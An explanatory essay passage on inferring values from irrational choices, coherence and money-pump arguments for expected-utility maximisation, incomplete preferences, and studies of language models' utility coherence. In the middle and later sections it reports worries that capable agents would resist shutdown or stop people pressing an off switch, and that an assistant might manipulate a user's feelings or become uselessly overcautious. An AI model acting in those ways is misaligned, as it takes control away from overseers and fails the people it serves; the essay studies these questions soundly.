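With $\beta$ at 0.5, the agent watches the dull film about one night in seven. In the model this is a random error, like pressing the wrong button, so it doesn't describe someone who knowingly and deliberately chooses the worse option.

The agent may not be making an error. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the same probabilities can arise when people always take their best option but have passing tastes that an observer can't see. Being in the mood for one of the actors in the dull film, for example, might raise the film's utility by 4 to 11, making it the best option. Economists usually read the formula this way. AI researchers often derive it from a direct preference for varied behaviour, though Rawat and Rust doubt that people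 have much reason for such a preference.

Random error also can't make a worse option more likely than a better one. The person in our example judged sleep better on each of ten nights but went to bed on only one of them. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the chance of going to bed so rarely is less than one in a thousand, so the pattern needs another explanation.

### Working back from choices to values

AI researchers often need to use these models in reverse, to infer what people value from what they do, so that an AI system can help them get it. One family of methods for this is called inverse reinforcement learning. An algorithm that assumes people's errors are random will infer that someone who stays up nine nights out of ten prefers to stay up. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong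 about what they value.

Evans and colleagues wrote an algorithm that also accounts for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, both naive and sophisticated. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but it leads past a doughnut shop and she eats there instead. If she had simply wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to a closer branch of the same shop. If Alice knows where everything is, the algorithm infers either that her choices are very random or that she is a naive discounter. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not so much more that she could walk past them. Beth avoids the shop by taking a longer route to the café, which suggests that she foresaw the temptation.

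In another test, an agent chose doughnuts on two trips out of three. The algorithm gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 human judges also thought it did. With so few judges, this is weak evidence that most people would think so. A version of the algorithm without hyperbolic discounting inferred instead that the agent preferred doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which kinds of irrationality to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without assumptions of this kind, behaviour reveals nothing about a person's values. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. For any behaviour and any values, there is some planner that connects the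 two. Suppose someone always watches the good film. Each of these explanations fits:

| What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Sleep most | Gives in to pleasures close at hand |
| The good film most | Always takes the best option |
| The good film least | Always takes the worst option |
| Nothing | Watches the good film regardless |

More observations wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Once we have described someone's behaviour, we need to add very little to say that they always do what they most value, or that they value nothing. An explanation based on temptation has to specify which pleasures tempt the person, when, and how strongly. Reversing both the values and the planner also produces an explanation about as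 simple as the original, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish what people want from what they want to avoid.

The results about simplicity assume that the explanations are written in a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the realistic explanation is more complex than the silly ones, but their claim seems plausible given how many biases psychologists have found.

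People work out each other's values every day, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. One such assumption might be that what people calmly say is best is better evidence of their values than what they do late at night. We rely on something like this when we believe Sam, who says while drinking that it would be best to abstain. But talking is behaviour too, and someone who defines preference by choice would give more weight to Sam's drinking than to his words.

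### What an observer can learn with assumptions

Skalse and Abate prove that even an observer who knows that people discount hyperbolically with $k = 1$ may be unable to tell from their choices what they would do if they discounted differently. For example, a second person might get 6 from sleep tonight and nothing from it tomorrow. On the night, this person values sleep at 6 and the film at 6.5, just as the original agent does, so both choose the film. Without discounting, however, the original agent would choose sleep by 10 to 8, and the second person would choose the film by 8 to 6. The observer could distinguish them by offering to lock the television the evening before. The original agent would accept, but the second person would refuse, because they prefer the film by 3.5 to 3 even then.

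In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid assuming how people choose. They train a model on examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind it, so that it can infer goals from new behaviour of the same kind. It worked well on simulated robot tasks, even when the behaviour was a very poor way of achieving the goal. But nobody has such a set of known goals for people who stay up late, and to make one, researchers would have to decide whether those people's judgments or their choices reflect what they value. Schwarzer and colleagues also report an earlier finding that the random-error model reliably identifies the best option only if people choose that option most often.

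Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone trying out different kinds of film. In one version, they assume that the person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well at identifying the best option by guessing the person's last choice, but can't reliably learn how much the person values each option. Someone who knowingly watches the good film every night instead of sleeping violates this assumption, because their average loss stays at 2 units a night.

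Experiments can reveal some biases that observation can't. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers people who misperceive their own experiences. Suppose half of a restaurant's meals are good, but a customer experiences a fifth of the bad ones as good. This customer behaves just like an unbiased customer of a restaurant where 60 per cent of meals are good, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the bias. But confirmation bias grows as the customer becomes more confident in the restaurant, and an experimenter could reveal it by arranging a long run of bad meals. An unbiased customer would then leave, while a strongly biased one would probably stay. The biased customer isn't akratic, because they think the restaurant is good.

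The same difficulties affect language models, which developers train partly on people's choices between possible answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns that models trained this way can inherit systematic irrationality from human judgment.

An AI system that had all of a person's rankings would still need a way to choose which one to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that request and order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might even learn to soothe her health worries so that she would enjoy the food more.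 Carroll and colleagues compare eight aims for the assistant and find that each either encourages influence that people wouldn't want or makes the assistant too cautious to be useful.

What the assistant should do seems to depend partly on whether Alice is akratic. If she has changed her mind about what is best, refusing her request would be overbearing. But if she still thinks fast food is a mistake, placing the order would help her act against her own judgment. The assistant could ask her which it is, though Levy warns that people can be wrong about what they judge best.

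## Must a highly capable artificial agent avoid dominated choices?

Someone who watches a film while judging sleep better loses something by their own standards. Some AI researchers think that a highly capable artificial agent wouldn't keep losing things it wants, and that it must therefore maximise expected utility. Their argument, which they call a coherence argument, goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. These are plans that leave it worse off by its own preferences than another available plan, whatever happens.
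2. Highly capable artificial agents won't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So it will be possible to represent them as maximising expected utility.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. People who accept it often add that such agents would try to gain resources and resist being shut down. In the version given by Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, agents that waste money through their inconsistencies do worse than their rivals, so competition may favour agents that behave as if they were maximising something.

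### Trading in a circle

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. Suppose an AI agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, each by more than a penny. In an example from Bales, it starts with an apple and makes three trades:

1. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana.
2. It pays a penny to swap the banana for a carrot.
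3. It pays a penny to swap the carrot for an apple.

The agent has its apple back and is 3 pence poorer. In every trade it preferred what it got to what it gave up, so it never acted against its ranking of the two fruits. It lost money because its preferences form a cycle.

An agent that looks ahead can escape this pump. It knows that it would swap a carrot for an apple, so accepting the carrot means ending up with an apple. It prefers the banana it has to an apple, so it stops after one trade. Philosophers have designed other pumps for agents that know every offer in advance. An agent with cyclic preferences can still avoid a loss by making a plan and keeping to it, but at some point it must take an option it ranks lower. The self-torturer does this by stopping at setting 300 while preferring 301.

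### Losing without ever choosing the worse

Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose an agent, like the person in Chang's dessert example, prefers pie with cream to plain pie but has no preference between sorbet and either pie.

The agent starts with the pie with cream and can swap it for sorbet, then swap the sorbet for plain pie. It has no objection to either swap, so it may make both and end up with plain pie when it could have kept the pie with cream. Decision theorists call this a single-souring money pump, because an earlier option comes back slightly worse. In the single-sweetening version, the agent starts with plain pie and can swap it for sorbet, then swap the sorbet for pie with cream. If it keeps the plain pie, it misses a free improvement.

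An agent that is offered both pies and knowingly takes the plain one chooses a dominated option. The agent in the money pump also ends up with the plain pie, but it compares pie with sorbet both times and never chooses something it ranks lower, so it isn't akratic at either step. Its preferences don't require either swap, whereas the fruit trader prefers what it gets in each trade.

Such losses could add up. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe an agent that swaps one thing for another, pays ten cents to improve the second, and then swaps back to the first. If the agent does this 100 times, it loses $10 and gains nothing.

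They still think that incomplete preferences can be rational. For example, someone may have no preference between bowling and a picnic, even after learning that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more than expected. They also doubt that any finite agent could consistently rank infinitely many possible outcomes. They suggest that an agent might avoid a money pump by committing itself to plans or taking its past decisions into account.

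### Is there a coherence theorem?

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem supports the first premise of the coherence argument. The theorems that people cite for it show something else:

- **The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem** identifies which preferences expected utilities can represent. It doesn't mention dominated strategies.
- **Dutch book arguments** show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss. They place no limits on what the agent prefers.
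- **The complete class theorem** does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Levine calls the von Neumann–Morgenstern result a "coherence theorem", but the survey's argument from competition covers only agents that pay to trade in a circle, so it gives no reason to expect agents to have complete preferences.

Money-pump arguments might supply the missing reason, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses. Thornley proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. An agent that has traded pie with cream for sorbet will then refuse to trade the sorbet for plain pie. It loses nothing by refusing, since it doesn't prefer plain pie to sorbet.

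Thornley also shows that the policy never makes an agent choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must choose between B and C. The policy could force it to choose against its preferences only if it preferred B to C and the policy ruled out B for being worse than A. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that knew what was coming wouldn't have given up A for a choice between two worse options.

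One critic replied by proving that an agent's preferences can't form a cycle if the agent puts a price on every switch between two situations and nobody can make money by leading it through a series of switches back to where it began. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding cycles is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. Putting a price on every switch also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

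The critic also objected that any statement of a theorem in ordinary English leaves out some of its conditions. The critic and Thornley eventually agreed on what the theorems prove, but not on whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Thornley seems right that leaving out the completeness condition matters, because the dispute is about whether capable agents will have complete preferences.

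### A rule that avoids dominated strategies

Petersen (2023) proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, using a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent following this rule rejects any plan it ranks below another that is still available. If several plans remain, it avoids any it ranks below a plan it could have chosen earlier, and may pick any of the others.

Petersen proves that an agent that plans ahead with this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The agent's preferences may be incomplete, but they must not contain cycles like the fruit trader's. The agent therefore avoids dominated strategies even though expected utilities can't represent its incomplete preferences. It is a counterexample to the first premise of the coherence argument.

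Each decision such an agent makes limits what it may choose later. Petersen shows that these limits don't gradually make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete, as long as it has known about all the options from the beginning. If it discovers new ones along the way, some of its choices may stop being arbitrary, but only up to a limit. When the options fall into groups, such as pies and sorbets, and the agent can compare options within a group but not across groups, at least one option from each group remains open to an arbitrary choice.

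A critic of Petersen's argument finds this less reassuring than it sounds. The agent may choose its plan arbitrarily, but it then acts as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but its choice was still arbitrary.

The difference matters because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI agents that let people shut them down. An agent with no preference about when it shuts down would have no reason to interfere with its off switch. But the critic fears that if the agent arbitrarily picks a plan in which nobody presses the switch, it might stop people from pressing it. Petersen's theorems show that the agent won't end up worse off by its own standards, which isn't enough to make it safe.

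### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences in a different way, in *Why Subagents?* (2019). Suppose a committee orders pizza and changes its order only if every member agrees. If one member wants pepperoni and another wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever it has. It has no preference between the two, yet nobody can exploit it. Wentworth showed that any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options are like those of some committee whose members each maximise their own utility.

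Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such a committee would do better by completing its preferences. In their example, David and John share a pizza and get these utilities from three of the toppings:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they start with mushroom, John vetoes an offer to swap it for anchovy. If they start with anchovy, David vetoes an offer to swap it for pepperoni. David's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and John's is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

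They could agree in advance not to veto either trade. They would then get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which would raise David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2. They would act as if they ranked pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. If one trade were more common than the other, they could use a lottery to decide who gives up a veto, so that neither loses by the agreement. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

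The example shows that vetoing each trade separately is a bad rule. Thornley replies that agents with incomplete preferences needn't follow it. They can compare whole plans and reject any plan that scores lower for one member and no higher for the other. In the pizza example, this rules out refusing both trades but leaves three plans:

| Plan | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both trades | 2.5 | 2 |
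| Accept only anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

None of these options is better for both members than another, so the agent can pick any of them without first deciding whose utilities count for more.

An agent that doesn't look ahead might still miss improvements, but it wouldn't know this and so would feel no pressure to change its preferences. Thornley grants that a far-sighted designer might complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but this helps only if the designer knows something about the offers to come. Suppose the agent must choose between plain pie and sorbet. Half the time, taking the sorbet would later bring pie with cream, and half the time, taking the pie would later bring a better sorbet. If the agent takes the pie with probability $p$, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5$p$ + 0.5(1 − $p$) = 0.5 whatever $p$ is, so a fixed preference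 for either dessert wouldn't help.

### When the agent doesn't know what comes next

Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers that they can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. He imagines someone who cares about love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them, giving love a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and money the rest. A career in accounting offers 0 units of love and 10 of money, while a career in music offers 10 of love and 0 of money. Both careers score between 4 and 6, but the weights that give music its highest score give accounting its lowest. The person has no preference between them.

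Suppose that choosing music leaves a 10 per cent chance of ending up in a better accounting job, worth 11 units of money. Choosing music then scores 5.84 if love has the higher weight and 4.26 if money does, while taking the original accounting job now scores 4 and 6 respectively. Each option scores higher under one weighting, so the person still has no preference, and Thornley thinks they may take the original job.

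Bales, Cohen and Handfield find a stricter standard plausible, on which an agent must choose an option that never turns out worse than the alternative and sometimes turns out better. By this standard, the person should choose music, which might lead to the better accounting job and never leads to anything they rank below the original accounting job.

Thornley rejects this standard because it can produce cycles. Suppose a coin toss decides which dessert each ticket pays out, and the agent can't rank any pie against any sorbet:

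| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain sorbet | Pie with cream |
| 2 | Pie with cream | Plain pie |
| 3 | Plain pie | Sorbet with sauce |
| 4 | Sorbet with sauce | Plain sorbet |

On tails, ticket 1 pays out a better pie than ticket 2, and on heads the agent can't rank their prizes. So by the stricter standard, the agent must choose ticket 1 over ticket 2. Likewise, it must choose 2 over 3, 3 over 4, and 4 over 1. An agent that followed the standard in every such choice could pay for a series of trades that returns it to its original ticket. This is a strong reason not to use the standard as a general test of whether an agent has pursued a dominated strategy.

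### Would a capable agent avoid exploitation?

Bales also rejects the coherence argument, but his objection is that nobody has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. The closest thing to one is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some bad outcome, a 1 per cent risk, a 0.1 per cent risk and so on without end. Each payment buys a real reduction in risk, so the agent isn't accepting a sure loss, even if its choices seem odd. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work if "preferences" are just dispositions to choose, although he doesn't argue for this in detail.

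Bales also doubts the second premise, that highly capable agents won't pursue dominated strategies, though it looks safer than the first. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three proposals Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Different majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Such boards survive anyway, presumably because these cycles rarely do much harm or because majority voting has other advantages.

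Anyone trying to exploit an AI agent with a money pump would have to know its preferences and have the right things to offer. Lying to the agent might well be easier. Removing every inconsistency from the agent's preferences would also take effort and computing power that its developers could use to improve it in other ways. Bales therefore expects some pressure on capable agents to behave more like expected-utility maximisers, especially where exploitation is a serious risk, but not enough to guarantee that they will.

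Even if the coherence argument worked, we might learn very little from its conclusion. The fruit trader could be maximising utility if it valued having a banana, then a carrot, then an apple. If we can include times and actions in the outcomes, we can represent any behaviour as maximising expected utility. The first premise is then trivially true, and we can't predict anything from the conclusion. If we can't include them, Petersen's agent shows that the premise is false. Bales thinks that to learn anything useful, we would also need to know what kinds of goals AI agents are likely to have.

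### Incomplete preferences and AI safety

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that safe AI systems must be able to handle incomplete preferences, mainly those of the people they serve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually have to pick one of two answers, even when they can't compare them. Someone who can't may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an AI system will model this person as less than fully rational. This matters for safety because a system has less reason to defer to people it models as irrational.

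Their solution to the shutdown problem gives shutdown instructions absolute priority. The agent first checks whether each option obeys the instruction, and considers its task only to choose between options that are equally obedient. No amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. This violates continuity rather than completeness, and such an agent might give up a great deal to avoid a tiny risk of disobeying. But Bales sees no good reason to think that capable agents must satisfy continuity.

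### Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model many pairs of outcomes and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the answers can vary with the order of the options, they asked in both orders and gave each outcome a range of utilities, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that a model picks $x$ over $y$ is then

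$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ uses the bell curve to turn the gap between the means into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick $x$ 84 per cent of the time.

A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would have cyclic preferences among a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes. This is good evidence that the largest models' answers mostly fit a single ranking.

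The ranking was less accurate at predicting what models said when they could answer freely, for example about which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that they were akratic in the other cases, because a utility estimated from many separate conversations may not match what a model would judge best in a particular one.

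Later studies found the same contrast. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the test with seven newer models on four topics, including animals and government policy. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic. But the outcomes the models preferred failed to work as incentives, leaving a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* points out that Mazeika and colleagues mainly measured stated preferences, and cites another 2026 study that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

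Numerical judgments are a harder test. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility, measured in dollars, could produce models' average ratings of offers that pair an item with a price. If it could, adding $5 to the price should reduce utility by the same amount whatever the item. The paper found that the models' judgments were not consistent.

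None of this shows whether the models' preferences are complete, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" will give an answer even if it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness. A more informative test would be to find two options that a model picks about equally often, improve one slightly and see whether the model then picks it more often. If it doesn't, its preferences may be incomplete. Researchers could then give the model the improved option and offer it the two swaps of the single-souring money pump. A model that often accepted the first swap but always refused the second would be doing what Thornley recommends.
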